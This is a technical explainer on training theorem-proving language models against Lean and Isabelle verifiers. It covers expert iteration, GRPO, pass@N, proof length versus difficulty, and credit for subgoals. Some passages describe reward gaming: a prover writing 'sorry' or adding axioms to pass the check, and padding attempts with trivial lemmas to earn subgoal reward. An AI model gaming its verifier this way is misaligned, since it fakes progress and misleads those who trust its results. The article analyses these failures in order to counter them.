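# Training theorem provers on verifier rewards: how easy subgoals and short proofs take over, and how to counter it

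## How a model is trained on proofs that a checker accepts

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language. Researchers now train language models to write proofs in these languages. Such a model, called a *prover*, reads a formal statement and writes a candidate proof, and the proof assistant acts as the *verifier*, accepting or rejecting it. This check needs no human grader, so its result can also serve as a training reward. The prover writes many candidates, and training makes the accepted ones more probable.

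A prover succeeds on easy statements far more often than on hard ones, so easy proofs can make up most of what it learns from, and training then mainly improves it on what it could already do. We can call this a "low-difficulty trap", though the term is not established. Whether it happens depends on how the training run samples, keeps and weights proofs.

### What Lean checks

Here is a small theorem with its proof in Lean:

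```lean
theorem twice_product (x y : ℝ) :
    2 * x * y ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (x - y) ^ 2 := by
    exact sq_nonneg (x - y)
  nlinarith [h]
```

The first two lines state that 2xy is at most x² + y² for any real numbers x and y. Everything after the first `by` is a list of tactics, which Lean's tutorial defines as instructions for building a proof. The `have` line makes an intermediate claim, named h, and opens a new goal for it. The indented line closes that goal by citing a library theorem that squares are never negative. Then `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, multiplies out the square and derives the theorem from h.

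The claim h is a *subgoal*, or lemma. *Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, proves the same inequality through an equivalent h and remarks that finding h is the only clever part. Proving h takes a single library fact. A subgoal's usefulness is therefore separate from how hard it is to prove, which matters once a training run rewards subgoals.

Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof and passes it to a trusted core, the kernel, which accepts it only if it follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If the last line of the example is deleted, the main goal stays open and Lean reports an error. If that line is replaced with `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal, Lean issues only a warning. The training code has to count that as a failure, or the model will learn to write `sorry`. It also has to check for a `sorry` in an earlier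 lemma and for axioms that the model has added to make its task easier. Both appear when Lean lists every axiom the theorem depends on.

Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and recommend checking both with a stricter tool called Comparator. It checks that a submission proves exactly the statements in a trusted file, using only permitted axioms. Even Comparator cannot establish that a formal statement means what its author intended.

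Rejection is a less reliable sign of whether a proof is correct than acceptance, because training runs also reject proofs for practical reasons. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the checker had 15 seconds for each proof, and any proof that took longer counted as a failure, even if it was correct.

### Expert iteration

The simplest way to learn from the checker's verdicts is to train the model on accepted proofs. Expert iteration, an idea from game-playing programs, does this in rounds. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied it to a language model that writes Lean proofs. *Prover Agent* (2025) credits them with introducing the method to formal mathematics. One round of their main experiment went as follows.

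1. Take about 25,000 statements from mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and run one proof search on each. The model proposes one tactic at a time. The search expands up to 512 proof states, with eight candidate tactics at each.
2. Keep the searches that ended in an accepted proof, and drop any proof step that duplicates one from this round or an earlier one.
3. Return to the original base model and fine-tune it, for one pass, on human-written proof steps together with the steps collected in this round and all earlier ones.
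4. Run the next round's searches with the resulting model.

Over eight rounds, the share of held-out mathlib statements that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The number of training statements it proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476, while the average proof length fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. Expert iteration may not have caused that fall by itself, because the design also favored short proofs. Polu and colleagues had trained the model to estimate how many tactics a goal still needed, and their search tried the goals with the lowest estimates first. The results still show that a prover can learn to prove more statements while its average proof gets shorter.

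In a second experiment, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by composing known ones, to a depth between zero and six, and supplied seed proofs only for a separate set of 100 at depth one. Expert iteration eventually proved six inequalities at depth six, while repeated sampling without retraining proved none. So a model trained on its own successes need not get stuck on easy problems, at least where the difficulty of the statements rises without large gaps. Their hand-written set of 327 contest-style exercises seems to have had such gaps, since the model proved only 100 of them.

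Many later provers write a whole proof in one go instead of searching tactic by tactic, which makes the loop simpler. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) had its prover write 16 proofs per statement and checked them with Lean. For each solved statement, it kept one accepted proof, chosen at random, for the training set. It then fine-tuned the base model on this set and began the next round. Checking took 10 hours on 8,000 processors in each round.

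### Group relative policy optimisation

Expert iteration of this kind throws the rejected proofs away. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, uses them too. The prover writes a group of candidate proofs for the same statement, and each earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO then scores each candidate against the rest of its group, making the better-than-average ones more probable and the others less so. The score is the *advantage*, which He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, write for a group of G proofs as

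$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of proof i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Two further terms restrain the update. Clipping limits how far it can usefully push the probability of any one proof, and a penalty (the KL term) keeps the model close to a reference copy. In the standard form every token of a proof, meaning every small unit of text, receives the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO with a single reward per proof therefore cannot single out the step that did the work.

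Suppose a group has four proofs and Lean accepts one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If Lean accepts three of the four, each accepted proof gets only +0.58. In general, when a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$$

which grows as successes become rarer. On paper, then, GRPO favours the rare success, though He and colleagues found that in practice it seldom raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs.

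When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (*OR Else*, 2026). Such a group contributes no gradient except through the KL term. This is common for statements the model almost never or almost always proves. If it proves a statement in 2% of attempts, a group of four contains no success 92% of the time, and even a group of 32 contains none about half the time. If it proves a statement in 98% of attempts, all four succeed 92% of the time.

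Once the model has mastered a statement, expert iteration keeps collecting proofs of it unless someone filters them out, while GRPO learns nothing from those proofs and wastes computation on them. To address this waste, He et al. held samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updated the model only when the buffer was full.

Current systems often combine the two approaches. *OProver* (2026), from the group M-A-P, alternates between fine-tuning on verified repairs of failed proofs and reinforcement learning with a close relative of GRPO. It uses reinforcement learning only on statements with a "non-trivial success rate", which excludes those where the attempts all succeed or all fail and so give the method nothing to compare.

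### Pass rate and pass@N

The share of sampled proofs of one statement that the verifier accepts is that statement's *pass rate*. It serves as a measure of how easy the statement is, but only for the model that wrote the proofs, and it moves as the model trains. (Polu and colleagues use the same phrase for the success rate over a whole set of statements.)

Benchmarks usually report *pass@N*: the share of statements for which at least one of N sampled proofs is accepted. The measure suits theorem proving because the verifier can pick out the one good proof among many bad ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

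$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In a test set of two statements, a model might at first prove the easy one in 50% of attempts and the hard one in 2%.

| Probability of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 50%, hard 2% | 26% | 74% |
| Easy 90%, hard 2% | 46% | 74% |
| Easy 50%, hard 6% | 28% | 93% |

The second row shows the trap. Pass@1 rises by 20 points but pass@32 does not change, because 32 attempts were already enough to prove the easy statement. In the third row, a gain of four percentage points on the hard statement barely changes pass@1 but raises pass@32 by 19 points. Reporting pass@N for only one N can hide either change.

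Pass rates depend just as much on the test set. OProver's largest model reaches a pass@32 of 93.3% on miniF2F, a standard set of formalised competition problems, but 11.3% on the harder PutnamBench.

### Length is not difficulty

People often speak of long proofs and hard theorems as if they were the same thing. Four quantities are in play.

- **The number of tactics** is the count of commands in the proof. The example above has three.
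- **The number of tokens** is the amount of text in the proof. One tactic with a long list of hints can take more tokens than five short ones.
- **The length of the written reasoning** is the amount of ordinary language the model produces before or between its tactics. *Lean-STaR* (2024) trained a model to write a thought before every tactic. A model can reason for pages and then submit one line.
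- **The difficulty of the statement** is how hard it is to find any accepted proof at all. The pass rate estimates this for a given model.

A problem from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much the first and last can differ. The task is to prove that a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc for any triangle with sides a, b and c.

Polu and colleagues' model proved it with a single call to `nlinarith`, the shortest possible proof if length is counted in tactics. But the call needed hints that the squares of certain differences, such as b − a, are nonnegative. Those squares don't appear in the statement, and `nlinarith` fails without the hints. Of the models in the study, only the one trained on the full set of practice problems found the proof.

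For the opposite case, *Basics* proves that min(a, b) = min(b, a). The proof shows that each side is at most the other, using the same library facts both times, and takes nine tactics, none of which calls for an idea. The textbook then shortens the proof with a command that repeats a block of tactics, so the theorem didn't require the original length. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to find shorter proofs that Lean still accepts, starting from 145,000 proofs.

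Models also add unnecessary steps to proofs, called *padding*, and Lean accepts proofs that contain them. Polu and colleagues' prover used more than twenty tactics to show that n/(n + 1) tends to 1, a textbook exercise, and several of those tactics only moved hypotheses out of the goal and back again.

Difficulty also depends on who or what is proving the statement. One contest problem is to find the sum of the units digits of all multiples of 3 between 0 and 50. A person has to work it out, but Lean can compute it directly, so once the statement includes the answer, the whole proof is the single tactic `refl`.

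Proof length does correlate with difficulty on average. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that success was strongly related to proof length, although several strong models' correct proofs were longer than their average attempt. The correlation makes length a tempting proxy for difficulty, but a reward based on length would misjudge the cases above.

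### Which proofs to learn from

In a hypothetical round of training, a model samples 16 proofs for each of 100 statements. Lean accepts 15 of the 16 proofs for each of 60 easy statements, one for each of 10 hard statements, and none for the other 30. Fine-tuning on all 910 accepted proofs takes about 1% of the examples from the hard statements. Keeping one proof per solved statement, as Goedel-Prover does, raises their share to 14%. GRPO gives each accepted proof an advantage of 0.26 if the statement is easy and 3.87 if it is hard. The positive advantages add up to 3.87 for every solved statement, so the hard statements again get 14% of the total, but that share comes from only ten of the 910 proofs.

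None of these rules depends on what the proofs contain. The fifteen accepted proofs of an easy statement may include a neat one, a padded one and several near-copies, and keeping only one means choosing among them. The 30 unsolved statements add nothing under any of the three rules, unless the run also gives credit for subgoals proved along the way. So whoever sets up the training has to decide which accepted proofs the model should learn from and how much each should count.

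## Why accepted proofs are mostly short, and whether models drift that way

A long proof gives a prover more chances to go wrong, and one bad step is enough for Lean to reject the whole. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability q, whatever came before. A proof of L steps then succeeds with probability $q^L$, and N attempts at it yield on average

$$N q^L$$

accepted proofs. At q = 0.9, that number halves roughly every 6.6 steps.

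Now take three statements whose proofs need 5, 30 and 60 steps, and let the model attempt each of them 32 times.

| Steps in the proof | Chance of success per attempt | Accepted proofs expected from 32 attempts | Share of all accepted proofs | Share when the run keeps one proof per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 18.9 | 93% | 55% |
| 30 | 0.042 | 1.4 | 7% | 42% |
| 60 | 0.0018 | 0.06 | 0.3% | 3% |

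The five-step statement is a third of the problem set but supplies 93% of the accepted proofs. Keeping one proof per solved statement removes most of that imbalance, because the model is almost certain to solve the five-step statement at least once and has a 75% chance of solving the 30-step one. Its chance of solving the 60-step statement is under 6%, and if it finds no proof, changing which accepted proofs are kept makes no difference for that statement.

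The share of short proofs also depends on whether one counts proofs or steps. Provers that write one tactic at a time train on pairs of a proof state and the tactic that followed it, so a 30-step proof supplies 30 training examples. The shortest proofs make up 93% of the data when counted by proof, but 68% when counted by step. With one proof per statement, they make up only 16% of the steps and the 30-step proof provides 73%, so most steps in a training set can come from longer proofs even when most of its proofs are short.

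### How retraining could feed back

The table describes a single round. Whether the next round's proofs are shorter depends on what the model learns from this one.

Most theorems have more than one proof. Suppose a statement has a five-step proof and a 30-step proof, and the model attempts each half the time. At q = 0.9, about 93% of the accepted proofs are the short one. If retraining teaches the model to choose between them in that proportion, the short proof will make up 99.5% of the next round's accepted proofs, because each round multiplies its odds by about 14. This shift raises the pass rate on this statement from 32% to 55% after one round, but it could hurt the model on other theorems that need a technique found only in the long proof.

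Competition between different statements works differently, because the prover does not choose which statements it proves. The next round can contain the same three statements in the same numbers, with only the model's accuracy changed. If training raises q from 0.9 to 0.95 at every proof step, the expected number of accepted five-step proofs rises by 31%, while that of 60-step proofs rises about 26-fold. Five-step proofs fall from 93% to 75% of accepted proofs, and the average length of an accepted proof rises from 6.8 steps to 12.6. Training mostly on short proofs can therefore make accepted proofs longer on average, provided that what the model learns from them carries over to long ones.

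The skills that short proofs teach might not transfer to longer ones. If per-step accuracy rises to 0.95 on the five-step proof but falls to 0.88 on the two longer proofs, perhaps because the model rarely sees their kinds of steps in training, the five-step proof's share of accepted proofs grows to 97%. A low-difficulty trap across statements requires both a skewed data set and this failure to transfer.

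### What the toy model leaves out

In practice, steps differ in difficulty, so a long proof can be more likely to succeed than a short one. A proof made of 60 routine steps, each with a 99% chance of success, succeeds about 55% of the time. A proof that consists of one `nlinarith` call might succeed in only 2% of attempts if the model seldom generates the right hints. From 32 attempts at each, Lean would accept on average about 17 or 18 of the long proofs and fewer than one of the short ones. Selection favours the proofs that the current model is most likely to produce, which are usually but not always short.

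The formula also assumes that the model writes the whole proof without feedback from Lean. A prover that works tactic by tactic can try again when Lean reports an error. If each try has a 90% chance of success and the prover gets four tries per step, it has a 99.4% chance of finding a good tactic at all 60 steps.

But Lean only reports that a tactic runs, which does not mean that it leads anywhere. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, give the example of proving that

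$$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \ge 0$$

for positive $u_i$ and $v_i$. A prover may split off the sum of the $v_i$ and prove that it is nonnegative, which is easy. Lean accepts the split, but the terms left behind can add up to a negative number, so the proof is now impossible to finish. A search has to spend effort on such branches before abandoning them, and their number can grow exponentially with depth. Retrying weakens the penalty on long proofs without removing it.

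The toy model also omits limits on time and output length, which in practice remove long proofs that would otherwise pass. It weights short and long theorems equally, though there is no reason to expect a real problem set to do so.

### Evidence that provers find mostly short proofs

The problem is older than language-model provers. In *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (2019), Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues built FLoP, a reinforcement-learning system that guides a small logic prover. In their 2021 revision, they observe that automated provers typically find only short proofs. They explain that the number of possible step sequences grows exponentially with length, so search fails beyond a certain depth.

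FLoP received a reward of 1 for finishing a proof and nothing for earlier steps, which makes long proofs nearly impossible to learn from scratch. When a proof was available, training therefore started near its end, and the starting point moved back one step each time the system succeeded often enough. In the toy model, starting five steps from the end of a 60-step proof raises the chance of a reward from 0.0018 to 0.59.

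After training on the single problem 1 · 1 = 1, FLoP proved all 1,800 sums and products in a test set, given 100 attempts at each and no backtracking. Its proofs averaged 367 steps. After training on 1 · 1 · 1 = 1, it proved 99% of a set of 1,000 longer expressions, with proofs that averaged 2,082 steps. These steps are small logical inferences and not comparable to Lean tactics. Still, the model had learned a repeating pattern almost perfectly from a very short example, since at 90% accuracy per step a 367-step proof would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

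FLoP did less well on a harder set of problems, which had random expressions on both sides of the equation. Zombori and colleagues found that it overfitted easily, and that easy problems in particular often have "shortcuts" that do not generalise. They switched to harder training problems. Training on one with a 113-step proof led to success on 32% of the test set, and adding another with a 108-step proof raised this to 67%. This compares one hard problem with two, so it does not measure how much damage easy problems do. It does show that the trap can arise without proof length playing a direct part, because training on an easy problem can reward a trick that works only on easy problems.

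Longer training proofs are not better in themselves. When Zombori and colleagues added two or three useless steps to the training proofs, the success rate of plain imitation of those proofs fell from 98% to 52% on the simplest arithmetic set. The success rate of FLoP, which explores around the given proof, fell only from 100% to 98%.

The most detailed figures on proof length in Lean come from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*. They ran expert iteration on Lean-Workbook-Plus, a collection of about 82,000 problems translated into Lean by software, and used more than 21,000 processor-days. Their system proved 10,880 of the statements and disproved 3,195, together 17% of the collection. When they counted only the shortest proof of each solved problem, the number of solved problems fell along a roughly straight line, on a logarithmic scale, as proof length grew.

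That is the shape $q^L$ predicts, but it would also appear if the collection contained more theorems with short proofs, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that the unsolved 83% may need longer proofs, which is plausible but extrapolates from the solved problems. Their timings give a reason for caution, since some of the shortest proofs were also hard to find.

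The length of accepted proofs evidently depends a great deal on how the system searches, as well as on the model that writes the tactics. Best-first search keeps a list of partial proofs and always extends the one with the highest score, here based on the probability the model gave to its tactics. The proofs it found averaged 1.66 lines. Wu and colleagues then trained a second model, a *critic*, to choose which partial proof to extend. From pairs of proof states, it learned to prefer the one nearer the end of a successful proof, and to prefer a state on a successful path to a neighbour that had led nowhere. With the critic, the average was 4.44 lines. The two averages may cover somewhat different theorems, because adding critic-guided search also raised the share of miniF2F problems solved from 59.4% to 65.9%.

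Late in the run, the same critic scored every unproved statement, and Wu and colleagues kept searching only on the half it rated most likely to be solvable. They had good reason to limit the search, since a solved problem took about 34 minutes of processor time on average and an unsolved one more than seven hours, so 98.5% of the computation produced no proofs. They also kept looking for shorter proofs of solved problems whose first proofs were full of irrelevant steps, and trained on those. But both choices tilt the training data towards easy problems and short proofs.

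Other parts of the design worked against that tilt, because solved problems left the collection and the search limit rose from 10 to 2,000 expansions per problem. Wu and colleagues report the distribution of proof lengths only for the whole run, so it shows selection for short proofs but not whether the model drifted toward them during training.

### A run in which proofs grew longer

The best-known figures on how proof length changes over training rounds show proofs getting longer rather than drifting shorter. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) ran ten rounds of expert iteration on about 900,000 statements. In a sample from an earlier round, proofs averaged 10.2 tactics, and most had between 6 and 12. In a sample from a later round, they averaged 16.7, and some had more than 30.

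A round went as follows.

1. Search every remaining statement deterministically, trying the 32 tactics the model considers most probable at each state. If this finds a proof, remove the statement and throw the proof away, because the model evidently finds it easy already.
2. Search what is left with random sampling. Add each step of every successful proof to the training set, and remove those statements as well.
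3. Fine-tune a base model on all the steps collected so far. If the round produced little new data, adjust the current model instead, by training it to prefer a tactic on a successful path over one that caused an error.

Filtering of this kind directly guards against a buildup of easy proofs. It also makes the rise in length hard to interpret, because removing solved statements would lengthen the average proof even if the model learned nothing. With 100 statements at each of the toy model's three lengths and one proof kept per solved statement, the first round solves about 181 of the 300, with an average proof length of 17 steps. Nearly all the remaining statements need 30 or 60 steps. With 32 more attempts at each, an unchanged model solves about 24 of them, with an average proof length of 37 steps.

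Xin and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the prover was learning to find deeper proofs. They may well be right, but the two samples cannot separate the effect of learning from that of the changing problem set, and they report no run without the filter. The same doubt applies to their finding that the model's tactics grew slightly longer, with fewer under ten tokens and more between 11 and 50. The wide spread that remained is still evidence against a collapse into a few stock tactics.

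Polu and colleagues saw average proof length fall in their main experiment, but they searched the same statements in every round, so they kept re-proving the easy ones, which stayed in the average. This does not contradict the other result, because that run kept discarding easy theorems.

Xin and colleagues also gave their search a way to compensate for length. It scores a partial proof of L tactics by

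$$\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}}$$

where $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives to tactic $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Every logarithm is negative or zero, so with α = 0 each further tactic can only lower the score. Compare a partial proof of two tactics, each with probability 0.1, to one of ten tactics, each with probability 0.5. At α = 0 the scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and the search extends the short one even though the model was less sure of each of its steps. At α = 0.5 they are −3.3 and −2.2, and the long one goes first.

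This correction cannot explain the growth in proof length, since Xin and colleagues kept α at 0, which penalises depth, throughout expert iteration. In testing, their prover solved 70.8% of miniF2F with α = 0.5 and 72.95% when they pooled searches with α at 0, 0.5 and 1, though the pooled figure partly reflects the extra searching. The correction also does not guarantee deep proofs. Wu and colleagues' benchmark searches ranked states by the average log-probability of their tactics, which amounts to α = 1, and without the critic they still found mostly very short proofs.

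### Gains that shrink from round to round

A training loop could also stall on theorems that need long proofs even if its average proof doesn't get shorter. *OptProver* gives some evidence on this. Li and colleagues started from BFS-Prover's successor, which was trained using about ten million tree searches per round (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*). They trained it further on mathematical optimisation, which studies how to minimise or maximise functions, and tested it on 400 undergraduate-level problems.

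After two rounds of expert iteration, pass@1 had risen from 13.25% to 28.75% and pass@32 from 32% to 50%. The first round brought the largest gain, and each later round added less. Li and colleagues suggest that the loop quickly improves the model on easy and moderate problems, after which mainly hard ones remain, and their long proofs leave little room for error.

Almost any training run that solves the easiest problems first would show shrinking gains, so they are weak evidence of drift. The rise in pass@32 is more informative, because solving the same problems more reliably would have raised only pass@1. The miniF2F results roughly fit that pattern, with a small gain at pass@1 and none at pass@32, though the extra training did not target contest problems. On ProofNet, a more general set of undergraduate problems, the finished model improved from 21 problems to 31 at pass@1 and from 42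 to 49 at pass@32.

Li and colleagues did not publish proof lengths by round, but they found that provers that write whole proofs at once produced much shorter proofs for the optimisation problems than for olympiad problems. They take this as a sign of difficulty. Where a model is less accurate at each step, only short proofs pass the verifier, so selection would produce the same pattern and little can be inferred from short proofs alone. In the toy model, lowering per-step accuracy from 0.95 to 0.9 cuts the average accepted proof from 12.6 steps to 6.8.

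Other proofs were short because they used library theorems. To prove that an injective linear map sends only zero to zero, DeepSeek-Prover, a whole-proof model, worked through the definitions in about twenty tactics. OptProver proved it in one line by citing a library theorem.

OptProver also wrote a proof of more than a hundred lines, for an inequality from the analysis of an optimisation algorithm. Li and colleagues attribute its length to the strictness of formal language, but many of the lines only reorder goals or replace a statement with its contrapositive. The search setting may also have contributed. They used α = 2, and when α is above 1, the longer of two partial proofs scores higher if their tactics have the same average log-probability.

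Giving the model long proofs from elsewhere did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues used language models to formalise two textbooks into about 2,000 theorems and 40,000 steps. After fine-tuning on these, the prover did worse on the optimisation problems than before. They attribute the drop to a mismatch in style, in which the model picked up tactics that Lean accepted but that did not advance its own proofs. They got better results by having the prover search for its own proofs of library, textbook and exercise statements. Such proofs suit the model, but they are limited to what it can already find.

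### Short proofs are not a fixed limit

AI systems now produce Lean-checked proofs of major open problems. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. The written proof fills 111 pages, and a Lean version covers the value of the exponent, according to Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. These systems need not find a long formal proof in one attempt. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find an argument, and another model took 17 more to formalise and verify it in Lean, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium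 Prize Problem*. Much less is public about how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied an October release of results, attributes them to an internal frontier model and gives the computing time, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result, but does not describe the training. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports the company's statement that the model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about unit distances was a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics. These successes show that models are not limited to short proofs, but they do not show whether OpenAI had to counter a drift towards them.

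### When to expect drift

Models are most likely to drift toward short proofs when choosing among different proofs of the same statement. If a run samples the same statements in every round and trains on every accepted proof, the model will come to favour the most probable proof of each, which is usually short. A search or filter that prefers short proofs speeds up this drift. *ProofOptimizer* encourages short proofs on purpose, by training only on rewrites that cut a proof's length by at least a fifth. Shorter proofs are often welcome, as OptProver's one-line proof shows.

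Stagnation on theorems that need long proofs is more damaging, and a falling average length is not a reliable sign of it. One cause is a sampling budget too small to find any accepted proof. In the toy model, a 60-step proof needs about 385 attempts for an even chance of one acceptance. At 32 attempts per round, the theorem would yield an accepted proof in about one round in 18. Removing solved statements frees computation for more attempts at the rest, which is useful even when proof length is not a concern.

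The other cause is poor transfer from easy problems to hard ones, and here the problem set matters most. FLoP's arithmetic is close to the best case, because a proof of two thousand steps repeats a pattern already present in a tiny one. Polu and colleagues' model stalled on hand-written contest exercises, which are closer to the worst case because the harder problems seem to have needed ideas that the model could not learn from the easier ones. In training on problems like those, easy successes will probably keep accumulating while the hardest statements stay unsolved, whatever happens to average proof length.

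## How credit for subgoals rewards trivial ones

If only complete proofs earn reward, a prover learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. Credit for subgoals is meant to let it learn from the parts it does prove. Suppose a theorem follows from three lemmas, and the prover proves each in 10% of attempts, independently of the others. It then proves the whole theorem in 0.1% of attempts, so it has about a 3% chance of proving it within 32 attempts. Those 32 attempts produce nine or ten correct lemma proofs on average. If training on these raises the success rate on each lemma to 30%, the chance of proving the theorem within 32 attempts rises to 58%.

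Credit for subgoals works if the model attempts the right lemmas. But a model that chooses its own lemmas can pick ones that are easy to prove and have nothing to do with the theorem.

Suppose a training run gives one point for each proved lemma and one point for the theorem. Five trivial lemmas, such as x + 0 = x, with a 95% chance of success each, earn 4.75 points on average. An attempt at the theorem with a 2% chance of success earns an average of 0.02. The reward for the theorem would have to be about 240 points to match the lemmas, and the model could still earn more from lemmas by adding more of them.

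The model can collect points for trivial lemmas and still make a serious try at the theorem in the same attempt. But the attempts with the most lemmas will then score best. For example, in a group of four attempts, one might prove the theorem directly while the others fail to prove it but prove five, five and four trivial lemmas. The rewards are 1, 5, 5 and 4. GRPO gives the correct proof an advantage of −1.68 and the failed attempts +0.76, +0.76 and +0.15, so the update makes the only proof of the theorem less likely.

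### Adding, averaging, multiplying or taking the minimum

A run can combine lemma scores in other ways. In the table below, each lemma's score is the model's chance of proving it.

| Lemmas in the attempt | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful ones (90%, 50%, 20%) | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| The same three and five trivial ones (95% each) | 6.35 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
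| Five trivial ones only | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Adding trivial lemmas to a useful set raises both the sum and the average of the scores, because the easy lemmas' high scores offset the hard ones' low scores in the average. It lowers the product slightly and doesn't change the minimum. Because every extra lemma lowers the product, even a necessary one, the product favours arguments with few parts. The minimum depends only on the hardest lemma, so the model can split an argument into any number of lemmas without lowering it.

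The product and minimum of the lemma scores differ only when the scores are probabilities. If the verifier gives each lemma 1 or 0, both equal 1 when the model has proved every lemma and 0 otherwise, so partial progress again earns nothing.

Under all four rules, five trivial lemmas on their own outscore the three useful ones. Switching between the rules cannot fix this, because all four give easier lemmas higher scores. It helps to give credit only when the verifier also accepts a proof of the theorem from the lemmas. Proving the theorem from trivial lemmas such as x + 0 = x is as hard as proving it outright, so it succeeds 2% of the time. If the proof from the useful lemmas succeeds half the time, the useful set scores 0.045 on average under the product and the trivial set scores 0.015. Under the minimum, they score 0.10 and 0.019. A lemma that merely restates the theorem makes this proof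 easy, but the lemma is as hard to prove as the theorem, so it scores 0.02. The sum and the average would still reward padding the useful set with trivial lemmas.

### Lemma credit in a formal prover

In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Isabelle proofs, giving it credit for lemmas even when it failed to prove the theorem. Most of the training theorems came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large library of Isabelle proofs. After initial fine-tuning, they ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 theorems.

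1. The model writes a *conditional proof* of each theorem, which may state new lemmas and use them without proving them. For half of the theorems, those where the model is most inclined to propose lemmas, the training code forces it to do so. It also writes a proof without new lemmas.
2. The model tries to prove each proposed lemma in the same way, which can produce further lemmas, down to a depth of three.
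3. Isabelle checks every conditional proof while taking its lemmas for granted. A proof that passes is *locally correct*. It is *globally correct* if the model has also proved all the lemmas it rests on.
4. One filter discards an example if a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem, for instance by restating it. Another deletes a lemma from a conditional proof if the proof still works without it.
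5. The model trains on the locally correct proofs, with a weight for each, together with human-written proofs of the same theorems.

The weight of a locally correct proof is

$$w = \gamma^{h} \prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i)$$

where h is the length of the proof, γ is a length discount slightly below one, and V(lᵢ) is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove lemma lᵢ. Dong and colleagues set γ to e^(−0.0005). A proof of length 200 that uses two lemmas, with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, gets a weight of 0.905 × 0.45, or about 0.41. The estimates count even if the model failed to prove the lemmas in that round, so a sound plan with an unproved part still has some influence.

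Each lemma's proof is a separate training example. If Isabelle rejects an attempted proof of the theorem, that attempt gets zero weight, but the proof of a lemma proposed during it can still get nearly full weight.

This design largely avoids the 4.75-point shortcut. The model proposes lemmas inside the conditional proof of the theorem, so when that proof fails, training does not reinforce the decision to propose them. But the model still trains on the lemmas' proofs, so an attempt with five trivial lemmas can add five easy examples to the data. Trivial lemmas therefore still influence training more when there are more of them, as they would if their rewards were summed.

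The filters do little to keep out trivial lemmas. The test for unnecessary lemmas checks whether a correct proof still works without the lemma, so it cannot apply when the proof of the theorem is wrong. In one case, the model was trying to show that the shortest path from a point in a graph to itself has length zero. It proposed and proved the lemma that the shortest path between two points is no longer than any other path between them. Its proof of the theorem contained mistakes, but the model still trained on the lemma. Even when the proof of the theorem is correct, a trivial lemma passes the test if a step in the proof depends on it.

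| Training | Archive test set | Newer archive entries | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without lemma proposals | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without lemma proposals | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning with lemma proposals | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with lemma credit | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

Reinforcement learning with lemma credit raised the pass rate from 40.8% to 45.5% on the main test set, and from 36.5% to 39.5% on archive entries submitted after the base model's training data ended. Both gains are measured against a model that had become worse after it was trained to propose lemmas. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, lemma credit scored 2.1 points higher on the main test set and 0.1 higher on the newer entries, but 1.3 lower on miniF2F (the archive results are pass@16 and the miniF2F results are pass@64). Dong and colleagues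 found that the model failed to propose meaningful lemmas for the miniF2F problems, and they suggest that such problems rarely need a hierarchy of lemmas.

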